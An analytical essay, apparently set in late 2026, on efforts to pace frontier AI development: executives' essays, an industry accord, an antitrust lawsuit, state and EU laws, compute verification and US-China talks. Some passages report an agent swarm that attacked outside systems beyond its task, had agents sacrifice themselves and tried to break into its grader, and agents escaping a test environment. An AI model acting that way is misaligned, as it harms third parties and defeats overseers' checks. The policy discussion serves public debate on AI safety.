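Amodei began the discussion on 12 September, about six weeks after the employees' statement, with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work to build their successors. The other was OpenAI's accident in July.

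In that incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to and the attacks had nothing to do with their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to break into the program that graded its work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more skilled swarm with the same tendencies might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and he urged every frontier company to act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own.

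An accident like this can change developers' incentives as well as their mood. In the race models, restraint is easier if developers expect to suffer from a disaster themselves. A warning that frightens several companies at once makes rushing look worse to all of them, so each has more reason to believe the others would also like to slow down.

Amodei also said he would use the extra time to study how to align dangerous AI. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared learning about alignment from them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He believes today's models are capable enough to show researchers what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

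### Three steps

Amodei proposed a plan with three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

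Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and asked governments to require it of other companies. The evaluators, from organisations such as METR, check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Such access could reduce the secrecy that makes restraint fail in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a company can promise to slow down and then race without being seen.

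But evaluators can reassure a rival only if they are free to report what they find and can give bad news without losing their jobs. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks, but those supervisors answer to the state. An evaluator who works at the company's invitation can lose a customer, as Chile's car-testing firms can.

On the day the essay appeared, Altman backed the call to slow down and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Within two days he added that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American companies (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Musk backed Amodei too. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare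 moment of agreement between competing labs, but saw other forces still pushing for acceleration.

Google's role is less clear. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said on 15 September that OpenAI had been working for several weeks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis runs. People who later sued the companies say Google's leaders were among those who publicly supported a slowdown. But it is easy to support a slowdown in principle, and the only promise in Altman's reply that an outsider could check was about evaluators, not speed.

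### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If two steelmakers agree to make less steel, their customers pay more. AI companies compete largely by improving their models, so an agreement to improve them more slowly looks like an agreement to restrict output.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that making exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

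A company can lawfully slow down by itself, and companies can jointly ask the government to regulate them. The legal difficulty arises when they agree with each other on how fast to develop AI. Amodei wrote that government mediation would help, and that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. A US waiver would not solve the problem in Europe, where Constantin reports that companies have nobody to ask for one.

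Four consumers sued on 18 September, six days after the essay. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX) agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they rely on public statements and press reports rather than leaked emails or secret witnesses. They want an injunction, a jury trial and three times their damages.

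The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. Altman said on 14 September that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation, and Lehane described the companies' joint work a day later. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. A company that asks whether cooperation is legal may therefore create evidence against itself, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against asking.

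The plaintiffs complain that the companies reduced the value of their subscriptions by going beyond asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. They don't object to those requests, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They would have to show that the companies agreed on how fast to develop AI, since sharing advice on safety tests or separately hiring evaluators would not by itself make anyone's chatbot worse.

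The damages could deter companies even if the plaintiffs' case is weak. Suppose 50 million people pay $240 a year, and a jury decides that an agreed slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5% less. Subscribers would have lost $600 million a year, and the companies would owe triple that, $1.8 billion, for each year of the agreement.

Antitrust class actions often take years, and this one is less than three months old, so companies can't expect to learn soon what the law allows. Guidance from regulators would help companies that want to share safety methods, but it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing over an agreement to limit the pace of AI development.

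### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that developers of frontier models should have:

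- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but it leaves room for laws later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

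None of these four layers limits speed. A company could double the pace of its research and still pass every audit, as long as its controls kept working. Signing is therefore little evidence of whether the companies would slow down together, but the third layer could make a later agreement easier to check. For that purpose, an embedded evaluator who sees training plans as they change is more useful than an auditor who confirms that controls work.

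Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more capable and independent, including a new personal assistant. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the second and fourth layers address a real weakness, because staff who find a problem need to be able to report it to someone other than the executives.

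Talks on actual limits proved harder. In October, Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The newsletter predicted that OpenAI would soon learn how difficult it is to pace AI at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

### Anthropic's delay and its five principles

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with an outline for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic was already taking. InfoQ, a Chinese technology news site, gives the details of both in *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). The table pairs each principle with the closest voluntary step.

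| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before each new training run or internal deployment, and disclosure of serious incidents | Reviews major new algorithms for safety before using them in training |
| Testing and audits | Tests by government or licensed outsiders for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, with power to stop a model | Held back some new models until it improves its filters against misuse |
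| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for independent assessors | Has begun giving such access |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build later ones | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment beyond set levels of capability without matching safety | Postponed its next major training run |

The most direct test of restraint is Anthropic's decision to delay training its next Claude model. The company moved the start of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, from November to January, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training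 of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Only Anthropic knew its original schedule, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose to delay or was already running late. Its staff transfers are better evidence of sacrifice. The company has moved dozens of technical employees from teams that make models more capable to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and it plans to move more than 100 others. Taking senior researchers off the next product hurts a company commercially, so it would be a strange way to excuse a late start. Anthropic has also built restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal. These are weaker evidence, since a company that fears its rivals would want them anyway.

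The 14-day rule applies to each new model that advances the frontier. For two weeks after training, Anthropic won't use the model for research aimed at improving later models, although it may use the model for safety work if it has found it safe. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks even this short wait would limit the "recursive" part of recursive self-improvement.

The effect of the wait depends on how fast research is going. If each model needs 60 days of work to produce its successor, and none of that work can start without the model, a 14-day wait reduces the number of generations in a year from about six to about five. If AI shortened the work to 10 days, the same wait would reduce the number from 36 to 15, and a 90-day wait would reduce it to fewer than four. So the rule slows development only slightly now, but would slow it much more if self-improvement takes off. In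 practice, the previous model can keep working during the wait, which weakens the effect. Anthropic also decides for itself which models advance the frontier.

### OpenAI's answer and the problem of measurement

OpenAI had been taking similar steps. In a footnote, Amodei credits it with assessing the risks of its internal training and deployment since the summer. On 18 November OpenAI published a description of its safeguards, *Managing Frontier AI Risk*, which InfoQ summarises. OpenAI trains frontier models without direct access to the internet and tracks research tasks through a central system called Control Room. Once a manager decides to stop a task, the system can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds, and if Control Room fails, the research models stop too. OpenAI also said it had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet safety requirements.

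Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed two principles for the whole industry. The first would limit how far superintelligence can exceed people, though the limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes each new level of capability. As Reece notes, Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how much smarter than people it becomes.

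Either approach requires companies to agree on how to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one method on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. By OpenAI's internal measure, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's models began to solve one open mathematical problem after another at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms per token, the models gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%.

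Companies could promise not to go below an agreed perplexity score until they reached a safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor a model than reading its written reasoning. Pachocki thinks AI might produce a burst of fundamental advances in pre-training as early as 2027, so he would want the limit in place before then. Perplexity is a number, so it leaves less room for argument than a word like "superintelligence." But companies would have to test on the same secret text, because a model that has already seen the text will predict it too well. The score also mainly reflects pre-training, so a company could keep to the limit and still make its model far better at hacking through later training.

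Computing power is easier to count, but a limit on the computing power used to train each model would not restrict progress from better algorithms. If algorithms became four times as efficient in a year, a company could keep to a fixed limit and still train a model that would have needed four times the limit a year earlier.

### Objections and replies

The lawsuit treats the slowdown as a private cartel. Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting the government to create a cartel through rules that smaller companies can't afford to follow. Amodei wrote that the regulation he supports falls entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. Sacks replied that a sample bill from Anthropic covers any model trained with at least 10^25 operations, while true frontier models now use about 10^27. He said California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. He added that the bill counts all of a model's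 training together, so a start-up that adapted an open-weight model of that size might have to pay for audits and embedded evaluators.

There can also be an honest reason to choose a low threshold. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given capability, so a threshold set at today's frontier would gradually miss more of the dangerous models. Sacks still has a point about start-ups, because a low threshold will burden many of them unless the law exempts companies that only adapt someone else's model, or measures capability directly.

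Amodei also argues that a federal law should mostly leave states free to pass stricter ones, and that complying with it should not shield a company from liability for harm (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite on both points. This doesn't prove that his motives are pure, but it makes his proposal poorly suited to protecting the industry.

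Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). They had been trading for less than two weeks, after the company raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market listing on record. If shareholders had seen the delay purely as a sacrifice of profit, the price should have fallen. They may have expected a joint slowdown to protect Anthropic's lead, or thought that avoiding an accident was worth a six-week delay. We can't tell which from one day's share price, and other news may have moved it.

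Whether the leader gains most from a slowdown depends on the form it takes. Suppose a rival is nine months behind. If everyone goes at half speed, the rival needs 18 months to reach the leader's present position, so the leader's advantage lasts twice as long. If everyone has to stop at a fixed level that the leader has already reached, the rival catches up in nine months. Amodei's waiting period is closer to slowing everyone down, and the limit proposed by Altman and Brockman is closer to stopping everyone at a fixed level. The charge of protecting the leader therefore applies more to a slower pace than to a fixed limit. Either one could still protect both companies from newcomers if proving a model safe were expensive enough.

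Delaying model releases raises a different worry, that companies will keep the strongest models for themselves, the government and the army while the public waits. Some of the users InfoQ quotes expect this, and a pause in releases alone would have that effect. Anthropic's 14-day rule and postponed training run differ because they restrict the company's own use of AI. Anthropic has also limited how its staff may use one unreleased model.

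Amodei unexpectedly sides with critics of self-regulation. He argues that one reckless company can endanger the public even if all the others are careful, so the law must eventually enforce the limits. The accord is instead based on the premise that companies should police themselves. Mowshowitz supports the idea of legislation but has little faith in Anthropic's example. He thinks Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top, and that its idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that a company could set a good example from second place.

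The hardest objection to answer is that China won't wait. Amodei doesn't want to stop AI development, and says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would use the American lead to gain time, tighten controls on chips, and seek cooperation with China on safety. InfoQ points out the tension between asking China to cooperate and trying to hold it back. The two governments have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

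By his numbers, a six-week delay would use up between a sixth and a quarter of the American lead of six to nine months, so the United States could delay once by that much and stay ahead. But Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. That is longer than the lead, so the United States would stay ahead only if China slowed down as well, either by agreement or because it lacked chips. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that seems right for short delays.

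### What the companies released

Frontier models kept appearing while the companies discussed slowing down:

| Model | Company | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | September |
| Gemini 4 | Google | By October |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | By mid-November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Mid-November |

These releases show that companies kept selling better models, but none had promised to stop. Amodei wrote in September that pacing did not mean halting training and that progress would still seem fast. The releases also make the case harder for the plaintiffs in *Buist*, who have to show that an agreement made their subscriptions worse during months when the products improved.

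A list of releases can't show whether the companies slowed down, because nobody knows what they would have released otherwise. GPT-6.1 Astra would have been on the list if OpenAI had not held it back. Training and testing a model takes months, so most of the work on the autumn's models probably came before the September essay. Releases also reveal little about work inside the companies. OpenAI paused training for a second time in late September, according to Fortune, but this pause, like the first, came after its agents escaped from a test environment.

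Anthropic's postponed model is a better test, because the company decided on the delay after the pledges and named a date. If the embedded evaluators can confirm when training starts and what Anthropic did with the extra weeks, its rivals will be able to respond to a verified delay rather than an essay. They could then delay their own training runs or use the six weeks to catch up.

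## Laws, subsidies and treaties meant to change the incentives

Google and OpenAI might not match Anthropic's delay, and Anthropic could cancel it at any time. A law or treaty can hold all of them to the same restraint by changing what they gain from rushing. It can penalize carelessness, reduce the reward for finishing first, or let each side see what the other is doing. Policies that share out the gains mainly address capture, though some also reduce the incentive to race.

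### Making carelessness more expensive

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the most advanced developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must report such incidents within 15 days, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

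SB 53 requires each developer to write its own framework and follow it. This makes a promise harder to break when a rival gets ahead, but a company can still promise very little. OpenAI's frameworks offer some sign that the law has affected what companies promise. Its older voluntary framework allows an exception when rivals are careless, but the one it wrote to meet its legal duties does not.

The penalties are small. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. In the earlier illustration, holding back a model for three months costs a company $1 billion in sales, or about $11 million a day. At that rate, a company that broke its framework to launch one day sooner would come out ahead even under the original maximum, unless the scandal cost it customers.

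The same amendments narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. SB 53 did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which the law's author, Scott Wiener, now calls a mistake (Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A few weeks later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI might have broken the law by failing to publish risk assessments it had promised (Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

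The European Union's AI Act has larger penalties. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, that is $1.2 billion, more than the sales lost in a three-month delay. But the Commission has had this power for only four months, so it is too early to know whether it makes companies test for longer.

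None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed a system closer to aircraft certification. A qualified outsider would test each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed. This would remove much of the reward for finishing a dangerous model first, since its maker couldn't sell it. But companies would still hurry to get their models tested, and might neglect dangers the test didn't cover.

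### Liability and insurance

Liability lets victims recover their losses from whoever caused them, so a company has to count harm to outsiders as its own cost. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and a $30 million precaution would halve that chance. If the company had to pay for all the damage, the precaution would save it $50 million on average and be worth taking. If the company would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, the precaution would save it only $10 million on average, so it would have no financial reason to take it. Liability therefore works worst for the largest disasters, and a company would pay no damages for a disaster that destroyed the courts.

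Compulsory insurance can reduce this problem, because insurers can charge careless firms more before anything goes wrong. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) found evidence of this in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, a study of underground fuel tanks in the United States. When one state stopped paying for clean-ups from a public fund and left owners to buy private insurance, leaks fell by more than 20%. Fuel tanks leak often enough for insurers to learn which ones are risky, but insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base their prices.

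California's legislators dropped liability provisions to get SB 53 passed, and industry lobbying weakened the bill, according to Winshell (2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*). People can still sue under existing law, as the families in the ChatGPT cases have done, but they have to prove that the company caused the harm.

### Would developers move abroad?

Companies often warn that strict rules will drive development elsewhere, and research on pollution rules suggests that this effect is real but usually small. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017), a review of the evidence, found that strict rules moved some trade, jobs and factories in the short run, mainly in heavily polluting industries, but that transport costs, access to customers and skilled workers mattered more.

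The European rules apply to any model sold in the EU, so an AI company can't escape them by moving its laboratory unless it also gives up its European customers. But a company that keeps a model for its own research has no customers to lose, so it could escape the rules by moving. A country that wanted to attract developers could offer cheap electricity and promise not to ask about unreleased models. Export controls give the United States some influence over where such a country gets its chips, but rules based only on sales would miss the models that matter most for recursive self-improvement.

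### Making first place less valuable

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. The charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. In models of AI races, this would reduce the reward for winning by making second place worth more, and so remove much of the reason to cut safety. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, and emails between its founders show how differently two people can judge each other's values. OpenAI was still competing in November 2026, when Anthropic had the top-ranked model.

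Governments could limit the number of developers through licences or mergers. Formal models give conflicting results on whether fewer rivals make a race safer, and evidence from car inspections suggests that cutting the number may not help much until only one is left. A single developer would be the easiest to regulate but could also capture the largest share of the gains.

A jointly owned project could combine a small number of developers with shared control. Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, and its members pay for machines that few of them could afford alone. The members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, include the United States, China and Russia. They signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to begin operating the reactor in 2016, but now expect to start research in 2034. Some delay would be acceptable in a project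 meant to control the pace of AI development, but the greater problem is that ITER never stopped its members from pursuing fusion on their own. A joint AI project would end the race only if its members also closed or limited their national projects, which is much harder than sharing the cost of a laboratory.

Another approach is to make safety cheaper by funding research. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, launched a £15 million fund for alignment research with several partners in 2025. That is about a ten-thousandth of what Amazon planned to invest in 2026. Such research helps most if companies can use it without slowing down. But it may also encourage a state to deploy a technology it had been afraid to use, as in the model of leaders and laggards.

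A cap on resources can also backfire. In one of the race models, it delays AGI but can make it less safe when only a few firms compete. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 80 for capabilities and 20 for safety. A government then caps it at 85. If the company thinks its main rival will keep using 80 for capabilities, it may do the same and leave only 5 for safety.

A better cap would apply only to capabilities and leave safety work unlimited, but the two are often hard to separate. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes, and it also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Alternatively, governments could require companies to reserve a share of their computing power for safety. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. Fortune reported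 the following May that the team had never received close to that much and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. If the law required such a share, someone with access to the company's records would have to check that it complied.

### Taxes, public stakes and wider access

A tax on AI profits can share the gains and weaken the incentive to race. In the earlier example of racing at a loss, racing alone was worth 4 with a prize of 30. A 20% tax would cut the prize to 24 and the value of racing alone to −0.8, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But the tax would have little effect on a government that wanted AI for military power.

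In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests paying for a basic income with taxes on AI companies or higher taxes on capital gains, if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. He also mentions capital accounts, which would give everyone investments of their own. Before that point, he favours insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job and tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs.

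The sums depend on how profitable AI becomes. Half of a $100 billion profit would give each of America's roughly 270 million adults about $185 a year, while half of a $2 trillion profit would give them about $3,700 each.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found that the payments had not reduced employment overall, though more people worked part-time. In 2016, when oil revenue fell, the governor halved the dividend to about $1,000 despite its popularity. Alaskans who objected could vote against the politicians responsible, and a dividend from AI would similarly last only as long as its recipients had some power over those paying it.

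A government can also own shares directly. The United States, for example, took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Public shares in AI companies would give citizens part of the profit, but a government that depended on this income would lose money whenever it told the companies to slow down. Non-voting shares held through a broad fund would create less of a conflict of interest than a large stake in one favoured company.

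Wider access to computing power spreads both the ability to build AI and the money from it. SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster at the University of California for start-ups and researchers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The cluster could help universities test models and train small ones. It would need to be thousands of times larger to challenge the frontier companies, and it would then become another competitor in the race.

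### Checking what rivals are doing

An agreement to limit large training runs needs some way to detect cheating. The chips and data centres that frontier training requires give inspectors a good deal to observe:

| Method | What it can reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns how many advanced chips | Makers could register new chips now, but many older ones are hard to trace |
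| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Software exists, but it needs protection against tampering |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Where large data centres are and how big they are | In use |
| Inspections of computing | What the chips have been doing | Researchers have designs, but no system that rival states trust |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and broken rules | Some legal protection in the United States and Europe |

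Advanced chips are easiest to count at the factory, because a few companies make nearly all of them, and harder to track afterwards. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many would be enough for a large hidden training run if one owner could gather them in one place.

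A chip can help prove where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer unless someone has stolen the secret key that identifies the chip. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install.

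Large data centres are hard to hide from the air. With cooling and networking, 100,000 chips of the kind common in 2024 use about 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, used aerial photographs to count 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, although the company had applied for a permit for 15. Thermal images showed that most of them were running. But training a forbidden model and answering millions of customers' questions produce similar amounts of heat, so finding a data centre does not reveal what it is being used for.

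Inspectors need more access to find out what the chips are doing. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The owner would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to check that the record and the fingerprints matched. They could examine a random sample of the chips. If a forbidden run used 1,000 chips out of 100,000, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time. The scheme works only if the owner can't erase or fake the fingerprints, and only for data centres that inspectors know about. Chips would need secure hardware that both sides trusted, and inspectors would need a way to check them without learning trade or military secrets.

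People can reveal plans that no instrument could detect. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the cases that management did not reveal itself, employees exposed 17% and the main financial regulator 7%. In health care, where whistleblowers can receive part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%. Rewards might therefore help as much as protection from dismissal.

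SB 53 offers no such reward, and late amendments narrowed the group it protects (Winshell 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). Contractors lost their protection, and the main provisions cover employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a secret training run might not qualify. An employee in China who reported such a run to a foreign inspector could face prison.

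Governments also have to decide who sees what developers report. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but exempts those summaries from public records requests. The state may learn that a company is being careful with its unreleased models, but the company's rivals won't. A regulator could reassure rivals by publishing only whether each company had kept to an agreed limit.

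### When a computing limit stops working

Even perfect monitoring of chips would become less useful as algorithms improved. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the 10^27 that today's largest models use. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, then in a little over six years developers could match those models without exceeding the limit. If the methods cut it to a sixth each year, this would take less than four years. To prevent this, the limit would have to keep falling, and the rules would eventually cover ordinary university and business computers.

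Developers can also spread training over many places. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters using computers on three continents. The model was far from the frontier, and long-distance training is still less convenient than using one large site. But if the method becomes practical for larger models, there will be fewer huge buildings to detect by satellite.

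### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The agreements between the United States and China are much more modest than any of these verification schemes. US and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

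The United States and China used different words even to announce their agreement to hold an AI dialogue. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), called it artificial intelligence throughout. Berkowitz also noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to report. By mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff the reporting channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

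The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese power companies, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick warning could prevent retaliation if Chinese officials answered and believed it. But they might not answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis begins.

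Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November meeting that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Such an exchange could make safety work easier for both without limiting either. The public results were more modest. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

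The next day, Bessent described a more specific understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation through AI without a human being involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that this had nothing to do with competition. The understanding goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But an officer approving a list of targets in ten seconds would also count as human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

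The two countries kept competing in the meantime. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Neither government has agreed to slow AI development or let the other inspect its data centres. The talks may raise each side's trust a little, which would help in a stag hunt, but they have not changed what either side gains by racing.

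### Banning superintelligence

Some people think limits and reporting channels are far too weak for the danger. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, but it has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

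The bill would end the race between American companies to build superintelligence by outlawing its development. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill's definitions are so broad that they would cover systems people already use. Another objection is that an American law would not bind China, whose developers are only months behind. A ban could begin in one country and spread, but the first country would risk being the only one with a ban.

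A treaty could address the second objection. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored those above 10^22. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered and monitored facility. Sixteen such chips running at 40% of their maximum speed would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a small hidden cluster would struggle to exceed that limit.

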